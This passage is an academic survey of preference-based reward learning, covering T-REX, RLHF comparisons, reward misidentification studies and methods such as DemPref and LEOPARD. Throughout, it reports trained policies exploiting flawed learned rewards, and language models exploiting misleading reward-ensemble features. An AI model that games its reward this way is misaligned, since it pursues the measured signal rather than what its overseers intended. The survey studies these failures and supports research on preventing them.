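The researchers trained models to summarise posts and follow instructions, and judged them with a stronger reward model instead of people. SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in most settings. The other methods included a variance-penalised ensemble and AdvPO, which uses the original comparisons to work out which last-layer weights are plausible. SignCert-PO doesn't use those comparisons and treats every direction of the weights as equally uncertain. This is some evidence that a cautious policy doesn't need an accurate posterior,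 although the methods also differ in how they use uncertainty during training.

Ensembles of reward models have the same weakness that Bayesian REX showed in Seaquest. Ono and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that a language model can still exploit a misleading feature if every model in the ensemble rewards it.

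## When the ranking is fitted and the reward is still wrong

T-REX's learned reward tracked the true score poorly in Hero and Pong, so its bad policies were to be expected. But optimising a policy for a learned reward can lead to bad behaviour even when the reward predicts new comparisons almost perfectly. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call this *reward misidentification* in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*.

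### High accuracy and failed policies

Tien and colleagues used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on the patient's arm. For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded runs in which random actions replaced between 0% and 100% of the expert's. The largest dataset had 324 runs, which gave 52,326 pairs, all labelled correctly by true return.

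They checked the learned reward on 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs, then trained one policy on the learned reward and one on the true reward. The last two columns give each policy's return under the learned reward.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned-reward policy | Success, true-reward policy | Learned return, learned-reward policy | Learned return, true-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
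| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The failure came from the learned reward, not from reinforcement learning. In every task, that reward gave the bad policy a higher return than the good one, so a stronger optimiser would not have helped. The data included runs by the expert, so the learner did not lack good examples either.

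In Reacher, the policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. The learned reward correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target. In the training data, though, states with high reward also had slightly higher joint speeds, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. That weight hardly affected any comparison at the speeds in the recordings, but the policy reached speeds far beyond those.

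More data helped only in some tasks. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate in Feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%. In Reacher, the same increase raised the success rate from 4% to 10%, but the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

HalfCheetah was an exception. With 7,140 or more comparisons, the learned reward rated the good policy about as highly as the policy trained on it, or higher. The true reward in HalfCheetah depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives as an input, so T-REX's success there is weak evidence about tasks with more complicated rewards.

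### The wrong side of the patient's head

The main error in Feeding is easy to reproduce in one dimension. Let $x$ be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, negative when the spoon is behind it. A reward for being close to the mouth is $-|x|$, but the network learned something more like $-x$.

| Spoon position | $x$ | Reward $-\lvert x\rvert$ | Reward $-x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far in front | 30 | −30 | −30 |
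| Just in front | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behind the head | −20 | −20 | 20 |

Nearly all the recorded runs approached from the front, where the two rewards are identical, so no number of comparisons between those runs can distinguish the rewards. The test runs came from the same source, so they couldn't expose the mistake either. If 3% of test pairs included a run behind the head and $-x$ got all of those wrong, it could still score 97%. A policy that maximises $-x$ keeps moving the spoon after it has passed the mouth.

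A few runs that ended behind the head, ranked below successful feeding, would have contradicted the wrong reward. But adding noise to a competent policy rarely produces such runs, and a person would have to think of the mistake to demonstrate it.

### Irrelevant inputs, wrong labels, larger networks and hidden state

Tien and colleagues varied four parts of the set-up to see what made misidentification worse.

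Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the control forces, but the network also received joint angles and speeds. Removing these distractors greatly improved the policy. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, because the reward there needs the signed distance as an input.

The researchers simulated judges who made Bradley–Terry mistakes, undervalued the early part of a run, skipped pairs of bad runs, or mislabelled 10% of pairs at random. The learned rewards kept a high test accuracy, but the policies trained on them got much worse. In one experiment the Bradley–Terry judge mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, so the 15% that T-REX tolerated on Hopper isn't a safe margin elsewhere. Validation accuracy was also a poor guide to choosing a reward, since some rewards with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.

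Larger networks helped consistently only in Feeding with the largest dataset. The next table shows why a better fit can be misleading. It uses EPIC, which measures how far a learned reward is from the true one over a chosen set of states, with 0 meaning equivalent.

| Learned reward | Distance on states in the ranked data | Distance on states in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
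| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Correct labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The larger network and the noisy labels each produced a reward that was closer to the true reward on the ranked data but further from it in the states the policy visited.

*Hidden state.* When the reward network in Feeding couldn't observe the food, the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it, and success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food. The reward therefore needs to see what the judge cares about, even when the policy doesn't. (The fully informed reward did much better here than the 60.3% in the main experiment, so Feeding results seem to depend heavily on the settings.)

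Reward learning failed on the Itch Scratching task even with correct labels, no distractors and all the relevant inputs. Scratching combines contact, movement and limited force, and the network didn't learn the combination. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had occurred.

These failures all occur because policy training drives the policy to states that the rankings don't cover, especially ones that the learned reward overrates. Held-out comparisons can't measure this because they include only recorded behavior. The lower bounds from Bayesian REX can sometimes reveal it.

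### Judges who look ahead

The Bradley–Terry likelihood can also misrepresent how people judge clips, because it assumes that they prefer the one with the higher sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues give the example of two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds toward the wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the other, the car scrapes the wall but avoids a serious crash. Only the second clip contains a collision, so it has the lower sum, but most people would probably prefer it.

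Their regret model can explain that choice. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

$$V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best return available from state $s$. Suppose every step costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal five steps away. Two steps toward the goal have a regret of $-5-(-2-3)=0$, and two steps away from it have a regret of $-5-(-2-7)=4$. Both clips have a sum of −2, so the summed-reward model treats them as a tie. The regret model gives a 98% probability of preferring the first.

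Knox and colleagues tested the regret and summed-reward models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared clips of a delivery van on a grid. Neither model predicted individual choices well. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for coin flips, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice the person made. Both models led to near-optimal policies with the largest training sets, but the regret model did so more often with smaller ones.

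Rankings of complete runs mostly avoid this problem. Regret and summed reward give the same preference between two runs if both start in the same state, both continue to the end of the task, and actions have predictable results. The difference matters for short clips that people judge directly.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) what happens if people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward. The learner then estimates each action's *advantage*, which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for the others. Using the exact advantages as a reward leads to the right policy.

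Using estimated advantages as a reward can cause errors when a task contains loops. If the estimates along some loop add up to slightly more than zero, the policy can gain by circling forever. If every loop adds up to less than zero, the policy will always end the task, even when it shouldn't. In 1,080 small-grid runs, using the estimates as a reward instead of choosing the action with the highest estimate changed performance in 75, and the loop totals correctly predicted the direction of the change in 73 of those. The researchers conclude that the mistaken assumption isn't ruinous on average, but often adds an arbitrary bias for or against finishing.

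### Means mistaken for ends

The regret model assumes the judge knows how the environment works. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) describe a judge who wants a robot to reach treasure on the right of a grid. The judge wrongly believes that leaving by the left edge brings the robot back on the right, and so prefers a clip in which it moves left. A learner that has the correct layout and assumes the judge does too will infer that the left edge has a high reward.

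They propose adding the judge's estimate of future reward to the clip's total reward and learning that estimate separately. The false belief about the left edge then goes into the estimate, and the reward remains correct. They prove that, under two assumptions about how the judge's preferences relate to one another, this recovers a reward that matches the judge's goals.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that ignoring such expectations can do much more harm than the 2023 results suggest. If people compare single moves by what they expect to follow, but the learner assumes they compare summed reward, then with unlimited data the learned reward for each state is that state's *value* plus a constant. States that lead to something good therefore get a high reward of their own.

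Their example has a waiting state worth 0, a preparatory state worth −1 and a goal worth a large amount, say 20. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the waiting state, and suppose it takes 100 steps on average to leave. The full cycle earns 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the learned reward for preparing is +1, because preparing leads to the goal. Under the learned reward, the cycle earns about 0.21 per step, but staying in the preparatory state earns 1. The policy therefore stays there forever, at a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

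Advantages don't have this flaw because they subtract the value of the state the agent leaves, so staying put or going in circles near the goal earns nothing extra. A reward that depends only on the current state, like T-REX's, can't include that subtraction.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* trained the people giving preferences instead of changing the preference model. After people learned to calculate either summed reward or regret, their preferences fitted the chosen model better. When they moved to a new task, the training still worked for summed reward but not for regret, perhaps because calculating regret had tired them. But a better fit didn't guarantee a better reward, since training people to use summed reward led to comparatively poor policies.

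### Benchmarks where a constant reward is enough

A wrong reward can also go unnoticed because a policy can do well on the test without a correct one. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on recorded data without interacting with the environment. In 17 standard tasks, they replaced every reward in the data with either the dataset's average or zero. The table shows the true returns for five of these tasks.

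| Task and data | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium skill | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 |
| Hopper, medium skill | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| Medium maze, random goals | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| Merging traffic, random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 |

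In six of the 17 tasks, policies trained on the average reward did better than those trained on the true one. Many offline algorithms stay close to the behaviour in the data, and Shin and colleagues show that the one they used becomes behavioural cloning when every reward is zero. If the data come from a competent agent, the policy will be competent whatever the reward.

As with the survival reward on Atari, a high score is evidence for a learned reward only if a constant reward scores much lower. Shin and colleagues kept the five tasks where uninformative rewards reduced performance by at least about 20%, most of which had random or varied data.

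### Wider coverage and better questions

Varied recordings give a judge more chances to rule out a wrong reward. From 1,000 random runs of a task that involves balancing a pole on a cart, Shin and colleagues learned a policy that kept the pole up for 111 of 200 steps, compared with 23 in the recordings. They also trained several reward networks and chose pairs of clips on which the networks disagreed. This beat T-REX with random pairs in four of the five selected tasks. In the medium maze, for example, it scored 86.4 against 71.6, where 100 is the score with the true reward. In merging traffic, random pairs did better, by 110.1 to 89.0.

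However well a learner chooses its questions, it can't ask about behaviour that is missing from a fixed set of recordings. Collecting comparisons during training can add new behaviour, but it doesn't always lead to a good policy. In an experiment they describe as preliminary, Tien and colleagues ran 50 rounds in which they recorded ten runs of the latest policy, compared them with each other and with earlier runs, and updated the reward and the policy. The policies remained poor even though test error stayed very low.

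They also tried penalising the policy for leaving the training data, using a classifier trained to recognise unfamiliar states. The policy learned to exploit the classifier as well, and performance got worse.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, had some success with a full ranking. In several of their six grid tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. Good runs stop at the goal, so a learner can mistake still water for the aim. Their method, IMPEC, keeps a ranked list of runs and picks the new run whose position should reveal most about the reward. A judge places that run in the list through a few comparisons, and its position gives a preference label against every other run.

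In a task with lava, IMPEC's average return was 17.7, versus 8.7 for standard preference learning. It had the highest average in five of the six tasks, mainly because fewer of its training runs ended up with the wrong goal. Picking single pairs by expected information did worse than the standard method in four tasks, so building the ranking seems to matter. But each result comes from five training runs, and the researchers call the statistical evidence not particularly strong. The method may also be sensitive to noise, since one trajectory misplaced in the ranking produces many wrong labels.

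Another approach is to ask judges for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes a method, ReCouPLe, that trains the reward network to base each preference on the stated reason instead of on other differences between the runs. It significantly reduced confusion compared with existing methods. In Feeding, a reason such as "the spoon stopped at the mouth" would show that closeness mattered, which the comparison alone doesn't show.

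Unlabelled data can help too. In a test from *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), a language-based reward model had to pick the odd one out of five foods. When four of the five were always fruits in training, picking the one that wasn't a fruit always gave the right answer. A model trained only on those labels scored about as well as chance on other foods. Adding unlabelled examples of the other foods was enough for the model to learn the intended rule.

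A developer can also look for reward errors in situations closer to those the policy will reach. For language models, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that a reward model's accuracy on an outside benchmark was a much worse guide to the final policy than its accuracy on prompts from policy training.

*CriticHack* (2026) applies the same idea to robots whose reward comes from camera images. The reward separated successes from failures, and task success rose during training, but the robots also handled the wrong object more often. Most early failures made little progress and scored low. Handling the wrong object looked like progress, so it scored higher than those failures and training reinforced it. The repair was to score each run again on images edited to put the objects that the instruction didn't name back in place, which required no new labels. Scoring the initial policy's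 failures predicted the problem before any optimisation. This check works for mistakes that the initial policy already makes, so it could easily miss one like Reacher's spinning arm, which may appear only during training.

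## Ranked demonstrations compared with human comparisons during training

T-REX and reinforcement learning from human feedback both learn from judgements about which of two trajectories is better, and both use the Bradley–Terry likelihood to treat those judgements as evidence about the trajectories' returns. With a linear reward, each judgement favours one half-space of weights over the other. In T-REX, the judge ranks trajectories recorded before training starts, whereas in the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues, judges compare clips of the learner while it trains.

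### The training loop

Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and reinforcement learning improves it on the current estimate of the reward.
2. The system picks pairs of short clips from the policy's behaviour. A person chooses the better clip, calls a tie or declines to compare them.
3. The reward network trains on the comparisons collected so far and passes its updated reward to the policy.

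Human judges first compare clips of an untrained policy, then give labels less often as training goes on. On Atari, they compare 500 pairs at the start, and after 45 million frames they label at a tenth of the initial rate.

The reward network is trained on the assumption that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, however large the difference between the clips. Every answer therefore has a probability of at least 5%, so one mistaken label adds at most about 3.0 to the loss. In T-REX's loss, the amount a mistaken label adds keeps growing with the difference in returns.

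| Task | Human labels |
|---|---|
| Simulated robots | 700 |
| Atari games | 5,500 |
| Hopper doing backflips | 900 |
| HalfCheetah running on one leg | 800 |
| Enduro, staying level with other cars | about 1,300 |

With 700 labels, the simulated robots nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The results on Atari were more mixed. The last three behaviours in the table had no existing reward function, and the two robot behaviours each took less than an hour of someone's time. Ranked demonstrations would be hard to use for the backflip, because someone would first have to attempt it several times by controlling the robot's joints.

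### What the labels cost

T-REX's 12 demonstrations give 66 pairs, about an eightieth of the 5,500 Atari labels. The pairs contain even less information than this ratio suggests because they all come from one ranking. Twelve items have about 479 million possible orders, so a complete ranking carries at most 29 bits, while 5,500 independent yes-or-no answers could carry up to 5,500 bits.

The gap in human time is much smaller, because a T-REX judge watches whole games. If a game lasts two minutes, comparing all 66 pairs side by side takes over two hours, while sorting the games with about 30 well-chosen comparisons takes about an hour. Christiano and colleagues' judges took three to five seconds per pair, and their experiments needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame.

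The larger practical difference is that human comparisons during training require someone to be available while the policy trains. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used up to 6,800 labels per game, which is about nine hours of work at their rate of 750 an hour. Their human judges labelled a new batch roughly every six hours, after every 12 of the 500 training rounds, so the work was spread over more than ten days. Ranking recordings requires no such schedule, and a developer can reuse the ranking for any number of training runs.

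Short clips may also be easier to judge. Ibarz and colleagues observed error rates of 5% to 10% for clips, while the Mechanical Turk workers who compared whole games for T-REX got between 12% and 41% of pairs wrong. But the judges also differed in how they were prepared. The contractors who labelled clips for Christiano and colleagues were told to play each game for five minutes first, while the Mechanical Turk workers had only a short description.

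Judges who compare clips sometimes reward the wrong things. In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, a judge for Pong and Breakout gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points, and so sometimes rewarded the agent for dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judge penalised dying, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. Rewarding something other than the score can also help. In the 2017 experiments, judges rewarded any progress toward passing cars in Enduro, and their agent beat one trained on the true score, which rarely passed a car by chance.

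### What happens when the labels stop

New comparisons cover the states that the policy now visits. If the policy finds a way to exploit the reward, the exploit soon appears in the clips, and a judge can mark it as bad.

Ibarz and colleagues tested how much updating the reward during training matters. They took the reward network from the best run in each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the frozen reward had been trained on every label from the earlier run, the new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward was still being updated. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and its predicted reward kept rising while its true score collapsed. The researchers found that agents persistently exploited the reward only when it was frozen.

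This is a concern for T-REX, which always freezes its reward. The frozen networks had learned from thousands of clips at many levels of skill, far more than 12 demonstrations contain.

Christiano and colleagues saw endless Pong rallies when they used labels collected early in training. This result is less relevant to T-REX, because those labels compared the play of an almost untrained policy, while T-REX's demonstrations include several levels of skill.

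New labels don't always correct the learned reward. Tien and colleagues' policies kept performing poorly through 50 rounds of new comparisons. A developer can also make occasional corrections without a continuous supply of labels. In Breakout, adding two ranked runs corrected Bayesian REX's evaluations.

### T-REX against comparisons on Atari

The appendix to the T-REX paper compares its scores with those of Ibarz and colleagues, who combined expert demonstrations with comparisons. Their method first trains a policy to imitate the expert, then improves it on a reward learned from comparisons. It also automatically labels clips of the expert as better than clips of the initial policy.

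The table also includes two agents that learned from comparisons alone. Their scores are rounded figures from Ibarz and colleagues, who used 6,800 labels for their own agent and 5,500 for the 2017 method.

| Game | T-REX | Demonstrations and comparisons | Comparisons only, Ibarz | Comparisons only, Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 3,335.7 | 4,100 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 221.3 | 85 | 100 | 20 |
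| Enduro | 586.8 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Hero | 0 | 35,000 | not listed | not tested |
| Pong | −2.0 | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| Q\*bert | 32,345.8 | 14,000 | 5,800 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 747.3 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

Brown and colleagues emphasise that T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games, while the combined method did so in only three of nine. The comparison is misleading because the combined method's demonstrations were 38 times better on average, by Brown and colleagues' own estimate. In Seaquest, T-REX had to beat a score of 600, while the combined method had to beat 101,120.

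The combined method scored higher than T-REX on four of the seven games on which both were tested, and T-REX scored higher on the other three. T-REX used far fewer labels. The T-REX paper says the combined method used 3,400 labels, but the scores it reprints come from runs with 6,800 labels plus 1,000 automatic ones.

Several other differences make the scores hard to compare:

- The combined method trained for 50 million steps of four frames each, T-REX for 50 million frames.
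- The T-REX scores come from the best of three training runs.
- Ibarz and colleagues hid the end of each game from their agent, so a constant reward for staying alive could teach it nothing. T-REX's positive rewards do favour survival.
- The agents used different reinforcement learning algorithms. The two columns for comparisons alone show how much this can matter, with scores of 1,600 and 0 in Enduro.

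None of T-REX's three wins over the combined method is clear evidence that its approach is better. In Q\*bert, a survival reward of +1 per step also beats the combined method. In Seaquest, the combined method's agent never learned to surface for air because the end of the game was hidden from it. Scores in Breakout depended heavily on whether the agent discovered how to tunnel behind the wall, which the demonstrations didn't show.

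Pong is the best evidence that human comparisons during training are valuable. Both agents that used only comparisons played almost perfectly, while T-REX was still losing. Hero is better evidence for the value of expert demonstrations, since extra comparisons didn't help without them.

Adding demonstrations to the comparisons also typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels beat one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone led to no progress, because an agent that never reaches a reward gives the judge nothing useful to compare.

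### What clips and full runs can tell apart

Suppose the robot in the puddle room also earns 1 for each move that takes it closer to the dock and loses 1 for each move away from it. All three routes start four tiles away and end on the dock, so the bonus adds 4 to every return. Neither a ranking of these routes nor a demonstration of the best one can reveal whether the bonus exists, because the order of the routes is the same with or without it.

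Clips can reveal it. Two moves across dry floor toward the dock and two moves away from it both return 0 without the bonus, but 2 and −2 with it. In general, a bonus of $h(s')-h(s)$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ changes a trajectory's return by

$$h(s_{\text{end}}) - h(s_{\text{start}})$$

The change cancels when two trajectories share a start and an end, as complete runs often do and clips rarely do.

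So clips can determine parts of the reward that complete runs can't. Those parts don't change which policy is best, but they can speed up training by rewarding progress before the robot reaches the goal. This may be why simulated robots trained with 1,400 simulated labels did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped. The extra detail can also mislead, because a judge who looks ahead adds a bonus of exactly this form, and a reward that depends only on the current state can't represent it correctly.

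Both kinds of comparison are poor at conveying how much better one behavior is than another. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* showed that comparisons contain information about the size of a difference only when their labels are noisy. Ibarz and colleagues encountered this problem in practice. A clip worth 10 gets the same losing label against a clip worth 11 as against one worth 100, so the network needs other clips with values in between to learn the difference. In Seaquest, their labels failed to convey how much more surfacing with a full load of divers was worth than shooting enemies.

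### Coverage matters more than the number of labels

How precisely comparisons determine a weight depends on how often that feature differs between the two trajectories. Suppose a feature differs by 1 in $n$ close comparisons and the other features are already known. Each answer is nearly a coin flip, and the standard error of the estimated weight is about

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose 5,445 of 5,500 comparisons in the coins-and-jumps game vary the number of coins, and only 55 vary the number of times an enemy hits the player. The error in the weight is then about 0.03 for coins and 0.27 for hits.

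The larger error may do little harm if the final policy gets hit about as often as a good policy would, but it does a lot of harm if the policy learns to get hit because the learned reward favors it. The data need to cover the difference between the policy that training finds and the policy a person would want. A fixed ranking has to cover that difference in advance, while comparisons during training can follow the policy as it changes. Even then, choosing clips at random may waste most of the labels on features the reward model has already learned.

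### Choosing the questions

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, had the learner construct the pair of trajectories that it most wanted a person to compare. The learner keeps a distribution over the weights of a linear reward. It searches for the two trajectories that solve

$$\max_{\tau_1,\tau_2}\ \min\left\{\mathbb{E}[1-P(\tau_1\mid w)],\ \mathbb{E}[1-P(\tau_2\mid w)]\right\}$$

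where $P(\tau_1\mid w)$ is the probability that a person with weights $w$ picks $\tau_1$. Each term is the expected share of the distribution that one of the answers would remove. Taking the smaller term means that the question has to be useful whichever answer comes back.

The three demonstrations with coins and jumps left a 90° wedge of possible reward directions. In the middle of the wedge, a jump is worth a third of a coin. The best comparison is therefore between two runs that would tie at that value, such as 5 coins and 2 jumps against 4 coins and 5 jumps. Either answer cuts the wedge to 45°.

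With exact Bradley–Terry probabilities, the formula gives its highest possible score to a comparison of two identical runs, even though the answer would reveal nothing. Each run has a probability of one half under every reward, so both terms equal one half. Sadigh and colleagues' approximation avoids this by giving either of two equal runs a probability of 1, so the question scores zero. Another solution is to maximise the expected information gain, which subtracts the uncertainty that would remain in the answer even if the learner knew the reward. This also favours questions that a person can answer confidently.

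In simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues found that their method converged faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't construct new trajectories. The evidence that choosing questions helps is weaker for neural-network rewards. Christiano and colleagues picked clips on which several reward networks disagreed, and this made performance worse in some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found that this approach was no better than picking clips at random and stopped using it. Shin and colleagues found that it helped on most of their fixed recordings.

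Constructing a question also takes time, and each one depends on the previous answer, so several people can't easily work in parallel. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik and Sadigh (2024) generate a batch of questions at once. One of their methods uses a determinantal point process, a way of sampling that favours sets of dissimilar items. They report that it needs few questions and little computing time.

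### DemPref: demonstrations first, then questions

Active questions are most useful once the learner has a rough idea of the reward. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, get that rough idea from demonstrations. Their method, DemPref, starts from the distribution

$$P(w\mid \tau_1,\dots,\tau_n)\ \propto\ \exp\left(\beta_D \sum_{i=1}^{n} w^T\Phi(\tau_i)\right)$$

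over weight vectors of length at most 1, where $\beta_D$ expresses confidence in the demonstrator. It then asks questions as Sadigh and colleagues do.

The formula avoids planning by leaving out a normalising term that would compare the demonstration with every other possible run. As a result, it treats any feature that is common in the demonstration as good. Given only demonstration C, with 4 coins and 5 jumps, it would favour a reward function that gives more weight to jumps than to coins. The answers to the questions then have to correct this.

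In three simulated tasks, the researchers measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights. They counted how many questions a learner without demonstrations needed to match a learner given one demonstration and 10 questions.

| Task | Questions needed without a demonstration |
|---|---|
| Driving | 30 |
| Lunar Lander | 35 |
| Robot arm reaching | 20 |

Three demonstrations were better than one in Lunar Lander and early in the driving task. In the arm task, three were worse than one but better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the demonstrations, since several poor ones make the learner more confident in the wrong weights.

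The full version of DemPref also includes the demonstration in its questions. The person ranks it against two new trajectories, and the winner replaces it in the next question. The likelihood of a ranking comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which treats it as a series of choices: first the best of three, then the better of the remaining two. For the three puddle routes, with returns of 5, 4 and 3, this gives

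$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+e^4+e^3}\cdot\frac{e^4}{e^4+e^3} \approx 0.67\times 0.73 \approx 0.49$$

Multiplying three Bradley–Terry probabilities gave 0.47, but this treated the preferences as independent evidence. Plackett–Luce avoids that assumption, and under the all-zero reward it gives each of the six possible orders a probability of one sixth.

Ranking the options was more informative than picking the best one. A learner that received rankings of three trajectories did as well as one that received only the favourite out of five. Including the demonstration in the questions helped most when the demonstration was poor.

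Fifteen people also trained a real robot arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person used Bayesian IRL with five demonstrations and a simple version of DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions, amounts chosen to give similar accuracy in simulation. With real people, DemPref did significantly better. Many participants struggled to steer the arm, and several IRL-trained robots avoided the obstacle so strongly that they never reached for the target. Participants preferred DemPref overall but didn't find it significantly easier, partly because each question took about 45 seconds to generate.

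*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a later DemPref paper, uses demonstrations for a broad but imprecise picture of the reward and comparisons to settle specific ambiguities. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) includes a theorem that demonstrations followed by active comparisons are the most efficient order. Intuitively, a learner that already has the demonstrations can choose better questions, even though the posterior for a fixed set of data is the same in any order. The same reasoning suggests ranking any existing recordings before asking for new comparisons.

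### LEOPARD: one likelihood for mixed feedback

DemPref uses demonstrations and comparisons in separate stages. LEOPARD, introduced in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025), trains on all its feedback at once. It accepts comparisons, good demonstrations, deliberately bad demonstrations and rankings within each group. (This Brown is Jason Brown of Cambridge, not Daniel Brown of T-REX.)

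LEOPARD turns all of these into *partial orderings*, which rank some pairs of trajectories and leave others open. A comparison is an ordering of two clips. Every good demonstration ranks above every run by the agent, and every bad demonstration ranks below them, a rule related to language-model methods that rank demonstrations above model outputs. For each trajectory $i$ in an ordering, the likelihood includes the factor

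$$\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}+\sum_{k \prec i} e^{\beta R(\tau_k)}}$$

where the sum covers the trajectories that rank below $i$. With two trajectories this is the Bradley–Terry model, and with a complete ranking it is Plackett–Luce.

Suppose someone gives two demonstrations in the puddle room, a good one that takes the dry route, with a return of 5, and a bad one that wanders over dry floor and never reaches the dock, with a return of 0. The agent has tried the puddle route and the detour, with returns of 4 and 3. At β = 1, the factor for the good demonstration is 0.66, and the factors for the agent's two runs are 0.98 and 0.95. Their product is 0.62, for a loss of 0.48. No factor compares the agent's runs with each other, because nobody has ranked one against the other.

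The paper proves that if the total loss is at most $\epsilon$, then for every ranked pair

$$R(\tau_{\text{better}})-R(\tau_{\text{worse}}) > -\frac{1}{\beta}\log(e^{\epsilon}-1)$$

A loss below log 2, or 0.69, therefore guarantees that every pair is in the right order. T-REX's loss has the same property, since no single pair can contribute more than the total. Some plausible ways of adding demonstrations lack this guarantee. For example, a loss that only compares the agent's runs with the demonstrations as a group can be low even if one demonstration scores below the agent. The agent may then never try that demonstration's behaviour, even if it is a necessary step towards the best behaviour.

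LEOPARD alternates eight times between updating the reward and training the policy. It also penalises abrupt changes in reward from one step to the next, which makes the reward easier to learn from.

Brown, Ek and Mullins tested it on four simulated tasks with 16 training runs each. All the feedback was simulated. The good demonstrations came from the best agents trained on the true reward, and the bad ones came from agents trained on its negative. One of the two baselines, AILP, combines adversarial imitation with comparisons. The other trains first on demonstrations with DeepIRL, a neural-network version of maximum-entropy IRL, and then on comparisons. The table gives each baseline's best result across several training settings.

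| Data | Method | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and comparisons | LEOPARD | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| | AILP | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |
| | DeepIRL, then comparisons | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| Demonstrations only | LEOPARD | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| | AILP | −45 | 554 | −100 | 555 |
| | DeepIRL | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |

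LEOPARD performed best by a wide margin in every task with mixed data, partly because the baseline was weak. DeepIRL did better in all four tasks when it used only demonstrations than when comparisons replaced half of them, so the two-stage method used the comparisons poorly. With demonstrations alone, DeepIRL scored higher than LEOPARD in Cliff Walking, although the results there varied a lot. The researchers also chose the amount of feedback based on how much LEOPARD needed to perform moderately well.

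The next table compares types of feedback within LEOPARD. The total amount of feedback is roughly constant, so a mixture of two types uses half as much of each. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 ± 574 | −252 ± 2 | −163 ± 20 | 1,510 ± 491 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 ± 555 | 580 ± 199 | −34 ± 26 | 3,000 ± 390 |
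| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 ± 386 | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2,630 ± 322 |
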